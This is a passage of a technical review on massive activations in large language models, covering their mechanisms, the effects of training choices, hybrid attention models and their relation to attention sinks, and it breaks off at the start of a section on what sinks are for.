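Researchers noticed extreme dimensions several years before they separated the two kinds. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first finding, in 2021, that certain dimensions of GPT-2 reach extremely large values. Also in 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues described outlier dimensions in BERT-scale models. In 2022, Puccetti and colleagues linked them to how often tokens occur in the training data, and Dettmers and colleagues defined them for larger language models by how many layers, tokens and texts have large values in a dimension.

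Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) then described the second kind in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's residual stream. When they gave LLaMA2-7B a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 values in a layer met both conditions. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. All the massive values were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or line break.

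Massive activations occur on different tokens in different models. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only on the first token. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they also occur on punctuation and on words that carry little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether massive activations were outlier dimensions by applying the definition from Dettmers and colleagues to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. Under that definition, a dimension is an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 texts. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such dimensions and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none of them contained the massive activations. The cutoffs are conventions, but the lack of overlap is good evidence that the two are different in these models. Some later papers still treat them as one phenomenon or call both "outliers".

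### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

To test whether LLaMA2 models depend on their massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote them in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B raised perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles from 5.47 to infinity and lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their averages over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47.

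The model therefore depends on these values but makes no measurable use of how they vary between texts. The largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the mean. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like bias terms, the constants a network adds regardless of its input.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on more models and found that many of them hardly need the values. Unlike the original experiments, theirs began each text with the special start token that most of these models expect. The table gives some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

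| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity by less than 12% in 8 of the 17 models that had them. The effect differed even between the two Gemma 2 models. Setting the activations to their means did almost no harm in any model, so they seem to be nearly constant even in models that don't depend on them.

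Part of the difference between models may come from the test. In OPT and Phi-2, massive activations build up gradually over many layers. Zeroing them where they first cross the threshold removes only what has accumulated by then, and later layers can add the rest. In LLaMA-2-7B, nearly the whole value appears in one layer, so zeroing it there removes it permanently. Owen and colleagues noticed that models whose values jump early and then stay flat tend to lose more performance from zeroing, but they call the pattern weak and give Gemma-7B as an exception. Zeroing the affected dimensions after every layer would be a fairer comparison.

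### From the early blocks to the late ones

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced where massive activations come from in Llama and Qwen models. They recorded what each attention and MLP block adds to the residual stream. Each layer counts as two blocks, attention then MLP, so the MLP in layer 2 is block 4.

In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 adds the extreme values, and block 62 cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to the same dimensions, so the values stay nearly constant until block 62. Other models follow the same pattern, sometimes with more blocks. In Qwen2.5 7B, blocks 8 and 10 of 56 add the values, and blocks 54 and 55 cancel them.

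The long plateau needs no special mechanism, because each block adds its output to the residual stream, and a large value remains there until a later block cancels it. The cancellation presumably matters for predicting the second token. If a value of 2,600 remained in the first token's vector at the end, the final normalization would divide the whole vector by at least 41, shrinking an ordinary value of 0.2 to about 0.005.

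### The MLP as a quadratic amplifier

In these models, the early block that creates the values is a gated MLP. Let $x$ be its normalized input. For neuron $i$, let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$, and let $w_{ki}$ be the weight with which the neuron writes to dimension $k$. The block's output in that dimension is

$$\text{MLP}(x)_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$$

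SiLU barely changes large positive inputs (for example, it turns 5 into 4.97). Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that on tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, SiLU leaves the gate values almost unchanged overall. It can then be dropped from the formula:

$$\text{MLP}(x)_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x) = x^\top U_k\,x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top$$

This is a quadratic form, so doubling the input would quadruple the output. Replacing $U_k$ with its symmetric part, $S_k = \frac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$, gives the same result for every $x$. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_j$ of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, and the output becomes

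$$x^\top S_k\,x = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(s_j\cdot x)^2$$

For the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is far larger than all the others, so only its eigenvector $s_\star$ matters much. If one merges the learned scale of RMSNorm into the weights, the normalized input always has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $\theta$ as the angle between $x$ and $s_\star$, the projection $s_\star\cdot x$ is $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, and therefore

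$$\text{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_\star\,d\,\cos^2\theta$$

The last line of the paper's derivation has $\lambda_\star\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ instead, which leaves out the square and doesn't follow from the line before it. For a perfectly aligned input in Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the correct formula gives $4{,}096\,\lambda_\star$ and the printed one gives $64\,\lambda_\star$.

The correct formula also shows how selective the block is. For an input in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output averages $\lambda_\star$. A perfectly aligned token produces 4,096 times that average. The formula gives the same large value for an input pointing exactly away from $s_\star$, but the approximation may not hold there because SiLU maps large negative gate values to nearly zero.

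A single neuron is enough to produce one dominant eigenvalue. Its contribution to $S_k$ has only two eigenvalues that can differ from zero:

$$\frac{w_{ki}}{2}\big(g_i\cdot u_i \pm \|g_i\|\,\|u_i\|\big)$$

If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are perpendicular, the two eigenvalues are equal in size and opposite in sign. If the vectors point the same way, one eigenvalue is $w_{ki}\|g_i\|\|u_i\|$ and the other is zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found neurons whose input vectors point in nearly the same direction and whose output weights to the affected dimensions are exceptionally large.

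They also found that the affected dimensions share almost the same $s_\star$, as expected if the same neurons write to all of them. A token that triggers one dimension therefore triggers the others too, and the ratio between their values stays nearly the same from token to token. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the two values largest in magnitude average 2,557 and −1,507.

### Super weights and the single-layer account

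Yu and colleagues had earlier described the same combination of large output weights and parallel input vectors. They called the exceptional weights "super weights", meaning individual parameters with an outsized effect on the model. In the formula above, a super weight is one very large $w_{ki}$. Setting it to zero would remove most of the massive activation from dimension $k$ on every text, so in a model such as Llama 2 7B, this could do much the same damage as overwriting the activation itself. In a model that tolerates zeroing its massive activations, a super weight should matter much less.

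Shi and colleagues give a similar account with more emphasis on normalization. In Qwen3-4B, the first token looks ordinary until layer 7, where the RMSNorm before the MLP produces a much longer vector for it than for the other tokens. This happens because the first token's vector is concentrated on dimensions with large learned scales. The MLP then amplifies the normalized vector into a massive activation. When they examined RMSNorm and the MLP separately, they found that the MLP was the main source of the extreme values and that RMSNorm affected their size.

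This mostly agrees with the quadratic account. Sun, Canziani and colleagues merge RMSNorm's learned scale into the MLP weights, so what Shi and colleagues measure as amplification by normalization is part of a large $\lambda_\star$ in the quadratic account. The claim that a single layer is responsible generalizes less well. It fits Qwen3-4B and Llama 2 7B, but Qwen2.5 7B uses MLPs in two layers, and other models build up their extreme values gradually.

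### Why nearly any token works in first position

Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item at the start of a text. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items developed massive activations there, but the same items rarely developed them at later positions. The share that developed them at the start was between 98.4% and 99.9% in all seven models tested.

The causal mask explains what is special about the first position. The first token can attend only to itself, so every attention head gives it a weight of 1. If $x_1$ is its normalized vector, the attention block adds

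$$\sum_h W_O^{(h)}\,W_V^{(h)}\,x_1$$

where $W_V^{(h)}$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ are the matrices with which head $h$ reads from a token and writes to the residual stream. This is one fixed linear map, whatever the rest of the text contains. At any later position, the output also depends on the other tokens the heads attend to. Training can therefore adjust the map so that it turns the first token's vector towards $s_\star$, and the next MLP with a large $\lambda_\star$ does the rest.

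A fixed map explains why a given token behaves the same way at the start of every text. It doesn't explain why 31,887 different tokens all end up near one direction, because a linear map sends different inputs to different outputs unless it discards what distinguishes them. A likely explanation is that most token embeddings share a component that the map amplifies. The exceptions fit this explanation because they are mostly rare characters whose embeddings have stayed close to their random starting values, probably because they seldom appeared in training. They would therefore lack any component that the other embeddings had learned.

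Periods and line breaks seem to develop massive activations in a different way from first tokens. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's learned scale, which makes their normalized vectors long, and many early heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself. This leaves them almost as isolated as a first token. This mechanism doesn't explain why LLaMA2-7B has massive activations on only the first period or line break, since every later period has the same embedding.

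### Training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch

Studying finished models can show how massive activations arise but not which design choices cause them, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, changing one setting at a time. The baseline follows Llama, with 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions, SwiGLU blocks and RMSNorm before each block. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of web text with AdamW, the version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. (They also list 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is only 10 billion, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.) They measured perplexity and the largest activation on text from C4.

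| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None (SwiGLU) | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Ungated GELU MLP | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer instead of the MLP | 12.5 | 688 |
| Attention blocks instead of MLPs | 10.8 | 637 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 1,447 |
| Four times the learning rate | 10.2 | 2,723 |
| Adam's $\beta_2$ raised from 0.95 to 0.999 | 10.7 | 1,855 |
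| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 1,848 |

Every MLP design produced massive activations, so the gated MLP isn't their underlying cause. An ungated GELU block produced activations nearly as large as SwiGLU's, even though its output isn't a product of two factors. Linear layers and attention blocks produced smaller ones and needed several layers to do so. The quadratic form thus describes how a gated model produces large values efficiently, but a model without gates can produce them another way.

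The size of the largest activation is also a poor guide to model quality. The model trained on 200 billion tokens had the best perplexity and less than half the baseline's peak, while the one without weight decay had by far the highest peak and a slightly worse perplexity. The paper reports one value for each setting, so small differences could come from chance, but the increase from 3,818 to 12,275 is large enough to take seriously. Other runs varied normalization, head size and gating, and their results are mainly relevant to attention sinks.

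### What limits their growth?

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied how the values change during training. In their experiments, weight decay ends the growth rather than causing it, although their title includes the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth".

They trained models of 51 million to 380 million parameters and also analyzed saved checkpoints of Pythia models. In one experiment, they took a checkpoint close to the peak and continued training with and without weight decay. The median absolute value of the activations, which measures their overall scale, kept rising without weight decay. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. The massive activation itself was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it leveled off instead of falling.

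They also trained models with different amounts of weight decay, $\lambda$ (unrelated to the eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$). With stronger decay, the massive activation peaked earlier and at a lower value, and without decay it didn't peak during the experiment. The peak size was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so cutting the decay to a quarter would double the peak.

They explain this as a balance between two forces on the weights $w$ that write to the dimension. At each step, AdamW makes the update

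$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda w)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\tilde g$ is the gradient after Adam has rescaled it. The first term makes the weights longer and the second shrinks them in proportion to their length. Suppose the push from the first term weakens as the activation's size $m$ grows, so that it equals $c/m$, and the weights' length is proportional to $m$. Growth stops when $c/m$ equals a multiple of $\lambda m$, which makes $m$ proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$.

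McClendon and colleagues chose the $c/m$ rule because it fits the measured peaks, so that fit isn't independent evidence for the rule. But the rule also implies that the weights' length should grow with the square root of training time before the peak, and their measurements match that.

The balance doesn't explain the decline after the peak, and the researchers don't know what causes it. In the 51-million-parameter model, the activation shrank from about 45 to 37 during the decline. The length of the weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5, but the activation per unit of weight length fell from 4.2 to 3.2.

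Those values are also below the 2024 cutoff of 100. McClendon and colleagues argue that fixed cutoffs don't suit small models, so they instead use the largest value at the layer where it stands out most. In their own models, this value is the top of a continuous range, whereas in fully trained Pythia models a few dimensions are far above all the others, so results from the small models may not apply to larger ones.

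Still, the two sets of experiments agree on the effect of weight decay, across models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters. The smaller peak after 200 billion tokens would also fit a rise followed by a decline, but one run isn't much evidence, and the pattern isn't universal. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest activation in Ling-mini rose steadily from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

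### Why the values sit on single dimensions

The need for a long, nearly constant vector doesn't explain why most of its length is in one or two dimensions. A vector with a single entry of 2,600 has the same length as one with 4,096 entries of about 41. Normalization without its learned scale would treat them alike, and the rest of the model could adapt to either. But the second vector would not count as having a massive activation, because none of its entries is above 100.

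Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attributed such alignment to Adam. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the coordinates of the residual stream simply rotates the updates too. Adam instead divides each weight's gradient by a running average of the size of that weight's past gradients. For example, if two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.1, Adam moves both by about the same amount. Rotating the coordinates changes the individual gradients that Adam rescales, so training takes a different course. This makes the individual dimensions matter to training, but it doesn't by itself explain why a few take such large values.

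McClendon and colleagues add evidence that Adam helps keep large dimensions large. In Pythia-410M, they compared the gradient's push on the weights that write to these dimensions with the pull of weight decay. Before Adam's rescaling, the push was around 0.0001 per unit of weight, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. Afterward, it was above 0.01 for the large dimensions and near zero for randomly chosen ones. They also cite Park and colleagues, who replaced Adam with an optimizer designed to avoid special axes and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. That model did not develop the usual outliers.

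Which dimensions become large seems to be a matter of chance. Three training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds had no overlap in their three largest dimensions. In the default run, the three dimensions that finished largest were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and stayed there. Some other large dimensions later collapsed, but Adam had pushed them about as strongly as the ones that lasted, so its push doesn't explain which dimensions last. A dimension's index, such as 1415 in LLaMA2-7B, therefore has no meaning of its own, and a list of outlier dimensions from one model can't be reused for a separately trained model.

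Another experiment suggests that training regulates the length of the whole vector more than the size of any one dimension. In the 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues enlarged either the massive activation alone or the 16 largest dimensions together, increasing the vector's length by the same amount in both cases. Further training removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second.

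### How common are they in newer models?

Chen and colleagues ran 24 open models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens) and recorded the largest activation anywhere in each model. In 22 of the 24, that activation was in the residual stream.

| Model | Largest absolute activation |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30,848 |
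| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 |

They report that 20 of the 24 models meet the 2024 criterion. For two of the 20, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, the printed peaks and medians give ratios of only about 59 and 742, so either these models qualify in another layer or the count is slightly too high. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails for a different reason than the other three failing models. It fails despite a peak of 7,968 because the median on the same token is 13.9, which makes the ratio only about 570.

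Within a family, larger models usually have higher peaks, but differences between families are much greater. The last two models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs. Their peaks are 1/23 and 1/14 as high as those of ordinary models of similar size from the same families. The mixture-of-experts design may not be the cause, since there are only two pairs and the models in each pair may also differ in their training.

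Three of the four Qwen3.5 models fail the criterion because their activations are small overall. These models also use ordinary full attention in only one layer in four. The other layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing the current token with each of them. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how extreme values behave in such hybrids in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. They tracked the largest value on a chosen token without requiring it to exceed 100, so their "massive activations" include some that the 2024 criterion would exclude.

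In hybrid models that use linear attention with one full-attention layer in every twelve, the extreme values peak just before each full-attention layer. This held in at least 99.4% of cases for all five types of linear attention tested. A further experiment tested whether full attention determines the location by training 340-million-parameter models with a single full-attention layer at different depths, and the peak moved with that layer.

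In one 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid, layer 11 adds a large value to a single dimension, and layer 12, a full-attention layer, subtracts most of it. The same sequence occurs in Llama 2 7B, but there it spans most of the network instead of two layers. The values last longer when full-attention layers are more frequent. In this type of hybrid, the average height between peaks was 18% of the lower neighboring peak when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. At the higher frequency, the peaks begin to merge into the plateau seen in an ordinary transformer.

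The pattern also appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters, from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. Qwen3.5's full-attention layers have an output gate, which can scale down what attention adds to the residual stream. When Su and colleagues added such gates to the hybrids they trained, the peaks became much smaller but stayed in the same places. The gates could therefore explain why Qwen3.5's values are so low, but nobody has tested this by training Qwen3.5 without them.

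Some hybrids depend heavily on these values. In six of them, Su and colleagues zeroed the four largest values on the first token before every full-attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell slightly on a test of everyday physical reasoning (70.1% to 66.8%) and severely on a test of finding a detail in a long text (36.9% to 4.3%). As a control, they zeroed four random values in two of the models, and performance stayed close to normal.

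## Do massive activations cause attention sinks?

In most transformers, the first token of a text has massive activations and is also an attention sink, meaning that many heads attend to it regardless of its content. Massive activations seem to help produce sinks in standard models, but researchers have trained models that have sinks without massive activations. There is also evidence that sinks cause massive activations during training.

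### Heads with nothing to fetch

An attention head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from each token's normalized residual vector. The weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$, and the vector that the head then adds to the stream at token $t$, are

$$a_{tj} = \frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_{i\le t} e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h}}}, \qquad o_t = W_O\sum_{j\le t} a_{tj}\,v_j$$

where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the head. The weights sum to one, so a head can't ignore every token at once. For example, an induction head has nothing to copy when the current token hasn't appeared before, but it still has to put its weight somewhere. Spreading the weight over ordinary tokens would add an irrelevant mix of their values to the stream. Putting it all on a token with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing.

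Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, introduced the term "attention sink" while studying very long texts. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and keeping only the most recent ones saves memory. On a book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content barely matters. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them.

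Deleting a sink does so much damage because it shrinks the softmax denominator. If the first token receives 95% of a head's weight, removing it makes every other weight 20 times larger, so a head that was adding almost nothing now adds a full-strength mix of ordinary tokens. The damage varies by model. Without the first four tokens, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B but only from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B.

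Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common sinks are. They count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average over a text of 64 tokens. The average would be about 7% if every token spread its attention evenly. They acknowledge that no principled way to choose the threshold exists. By this measure, 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B have sinks. With random tokens instead of real text, the shares were still 70%, 90% and 91%.

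### The first token as an off switch

Gurnee and colleagues measured how little a head adds when it attends to the first token. In their GPT-2 Medium model, this token is a special marker for the beginning of a text, so the vector that a head copies from it is the same for every prompt. For the median head, this vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If a head puts 95% of its weight on the marker and 5% on ordinary tokens whose vectors have length 1, it is nearly off, because it adds a vector of length 0.1 at most.

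How far a head switches off can vary from token to token, because the weights depend on the current token's query. Gurnee and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that control this. Ignoring normalization and the factor of $\sqrt{d_h}$, a neuron that adds $a_i\,w_{\text{out},i}$ to the stream changes a later head's score for the first token by $a_i$ times

$$h_i = (W_Q\,w_{\text{out},i})\cdot k_1$$

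where $k_1$ is the first token's key. They scale every output vector to length 1 before comparing neurons. A neuron with a high positive $h_i$ is an attention-deactivation neuron, since its activity sends the head's attention to the first token. A neuron with a strongly negative $h_i$ switches the head on.

Neuron 4.3594 has the highest score of any layer 4 neuron for head 0 in layer 5. The researchers removed its contribution from that head's input at tokens in the second half of the context. Where the neuron had been active, the head attended less to the first token and produced a longer output vector. They give five more examples of neurons that switch heads on or off. The direction of these effects can already be predicted from the weights, so the experiment mainly confirms that nothing else in the head cancels them. It does not show how many heads depend on such neurons or how much the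 model's predictions would suffer without them.

### How massive activations can produce a sink

RMSNorm shrinks massive activations before they reach the attention block. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive values are 2,557 and −1,507. Ignoring the learned scale, RMSNorm divides the whole vector by about 46, which reduces these values to 55 and −32, and a typical value of 0.2 to 0.004.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the normalized vector of a token with massive activations as sparse and nearly constant. Almost all of its length is in two dimensions, and the values there are about the same for all of these tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the tokens' residual vectors point in different directions before the MLP that creates the massive activations, but the cosine similarity between them is close to 1 afterward.

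The first token's key is $W_K$ times its normalized vector, so it is approximately

$$k_1 \approx 55\,w_a - 32\,w_b$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the columns of $W_K$ for the two dimensions. This key hardly changes from one text to the next. Training can therefore adjust the head so that most queries point towards it, and the head will attend to the first token unless another token's key matches better. In heads without a sink, ordinary queries are no closer to this key than to the others.

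Gu and colleagues found the same geometry in LLaMA3-8B. The first token's keys are shorter than those of other tokens, which should lower its attention scores, but their angle to the queries is small enough that its scores are still higher.

They also tested texts made of a single repeated token. They prove that in models with rotary encoding, every copy has the same residual vector, so all the copies have massive activations. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 92% to zero in LLaMA2-7B and from 97% to zero in Mistral-7B. In GPT-2 XL, whose position vectors distinguish the copies, the share was still 62%. These results fit the idea that massive activations attract attention. But the copies in the rotary models are identical in every other respect too, so a different mechanism would also have been unlikely to single out the first one.

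In the models that Shi and colleagues studied, sinks appear in the layer right after the one that creates the massive activations. Masking some attention-input dimensions with large learned scales partly weakened the sinks and raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's scores on five tasks by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. The order of the layers and the weakened sinks are further evidence that standard models use massive activations to form sinks. But these models learned both together, and a model that couldn't develop massive activations might form sinks in another way.

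### Training models without massive activations

The 7-billion-parameter models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained from scratch provide a direct test. For each model, they report the sink ratio, which is the share of attention heads that have a sink:

$$\text{sink ratio} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\left[\max_{k\le T/2}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=k}^{T} a^{l,h}_{tk} > 0.3\right]$$

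Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $T$ is 64 tokens. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This measure is close to the one Gu and colleagues use, but it counts a sink on any token in the first half of the text.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RMSNorm before each block, 32 heads of 128 dimensions) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
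| Second RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Second RMSNorm, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| 32 heads of 8 dimensions | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of 8 dimensions | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| Gate for each head, based on the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate for each channel, based on the hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
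| One gate per token, based on the hidden state | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gate for each head, not based on any input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

The second RMSNorm rescales each block's output before it joins the residual stream, which limits how large a value any block can add. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with an S-shaped function that acts on each coordinate separately. A value of 3,000 then comes out about the same as 30 and can't shrink the other coordinates.

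All three normalization changes greatly reduced the largest activation and slightly improved perplexity over the baseline. The sink ratio fell by at most four percentage points, and with DynamicTanh it rose. Sinks can therefore exist without massive activations. The model whose largest activation was 92 is the clearest example, because the other two models peaked at 520 and 153, still above the 2024 cutoff of 100. With DynamicTanh, the first token remained the sink, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't identify the mechanism.

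Weight decay also affects sinks and massive activations differently. Training without it more than tripled the largest activation but lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 33.8%. Gu and colleagues also found that weight decay can increase sinks. In their models with about 60 million parameters, raising the weight decay coefficient from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with sinks from 15% to 41%, although still stronger decay eventually eliminated the sinks and made the models much worse.

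The baseline's 46.0% is about half the share that Gu and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B. The baseline was trained on far less text, which may partly explain the gap, since doubling its training text raised the share to 63.3%. The normalization results might differ in fully trained models, where most heads have sinks.

### Smaller heads and gates

Reducing each head from 128 dimensions to 8 nearly eliminated sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a small head has too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the other keys. The change also cut the model's total attention capacity to one-sixteenth, which could have contributed to the drop and probably explains much of the higher perplexity. When they restored the total by using 512 heads of 8 dimensions, the sink ratio was still only 11.0%, so head size matters even when total capacity is unchanged.

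A gate gives an attention head another way to switch off. It multiplies the head's output by a factor, so a factor close to zero nearly removes the output even though the attention weights still sum to one. Separate gates for each head or channel almost eliminated both sinks and massive activations when the factor depended on the token's current hidden state, and perplexity was no worse than the baseline's.

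Gates that didn't depend on context had much less effect on sinks. The sink ratio was 41.1% when the gate depended only on position and 31.1% when it depended only on the token's embedding. A head may need to be on at one occurrence of "bank" and off at the next, but neither kind of gate can reliably switch it that way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks act as an implicit gate, which becomes unnecessary once the model has an explicit one.

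A single context-dependent gate for the whole token reduced the largest activation to 316 but left a sink ratio of 31.2%. One shared gate can't switch off one head while leaving another on, which means many heads would still need a sink.

### Do sinks cause massive activations?

Smaller heads and context-dependent gates both target attention, but they also reduced massive activations. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, offer an explanation. They argue that sinks lead to massive activations through the gradients that training sends backward through the network. For one head, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the value of token $s$ is

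$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the head's weighted mix of values at token $t$. The attention weights that carry values forward also carry gradients back. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a first token that receives 60% of a head's attention collects a total weight of about 1,229. The other tokens collect an average of 0.4 each.

Chen, Lin and Yao call this concentration a gradient sink. They compared the first token's total gradient at the attention block's normalized input with the average for the next 31 tokens. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times as large, both in models they trained and in four released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

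A long residual vector reduces this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. If $x$ is the input to RMSNorm and $g_y$ is the gradient at its output, then

$$\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\| \le \frac{\max_j|\gamma_j|}{\text{rms}(x)}\,\|g_y\|$$

where $\text{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the vector's entries. Making the vector 200 times longer lowers this limit by a factor of 200. Massive activations may therefore arise because they protect earlier layers from the large gradient at the sink.

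McClendon and colleagues tested this relationship by ablating large dimensions one at a time. The gradient multiplied by $\text{rms}(x)$ stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as expected if the gradient is inversely proportional to the vector's length. Removing the massive activation changed $\text{rms}(x)$ by only about 5%, so the theory applies to the length of the sink token's whole vector.

To test whether the gradients actually cause massive activations, Chen, Lin and Yao trained models with a modification called V-scale. It replaces each value vector with

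$$\hat v = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}\,v$$

where $C$ is a learned constant for each head. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so they are affected most. For example, if $\|v\|^2$ is a tenth of $C$, the value shrinks to 9% of its length, and so does the gradient in every direction perpendicular to $v$. Long value vectors and their gradients barely change.

In a model with 300 million parameters, V-scale reduced the first token's gradient from about 40 times its neighbors' average to 5.6 times. Massive activations became much weaker, but the sinks remained. The 1-billion-parameter version gave a similar result. It performed about as well as its baseline on standard tests and was better at retrieving one of several items from a long text (71.6% versus 65.0% with 2,048 tokens).

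V-scale changes both the values and the gradients, so they also trained a 300-million-parameter control in which only the gradients changed. This suppressed massive activations about as much as V-scale did, but substantial sinks remained. The control could still compute everything the original model could, so this is good evidence that gradients contribute to massive activations. But the altered gradients no longer matched the loss exactly and could have affected training in other ways. All the models they trained were also small and similar to Llama.

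An experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues seems to conflict with this theory. They trained a model to predict only tokens at positions 1,024 to 4,096, and its sink ratio fell to 13.0%. If sinks drive massive activations, the largest activation should have fallen too, but it rose to 38,470, ten times the baseline. The conflict may arise because they measured sinks on 64-token texts, and the model was never trained to predict tokens that early. Its heads may have had many more sinks at the later positions. Measuring attention there would help settle the question.

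In a standard transformer, attention sinks and massive activations probably reinforce each other. Sinks create a large gradient that promotes massive activations, and massive activations give the sink token a stable key that more heads can learn to match.

### What are sinks for?

A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), treats sinks as a persistent problem that makes models harder to interpret and worsens hallucinations. Several accounts of their origin instead give them a useful function. The accounts differ in which changes to a model should make sinks less common:

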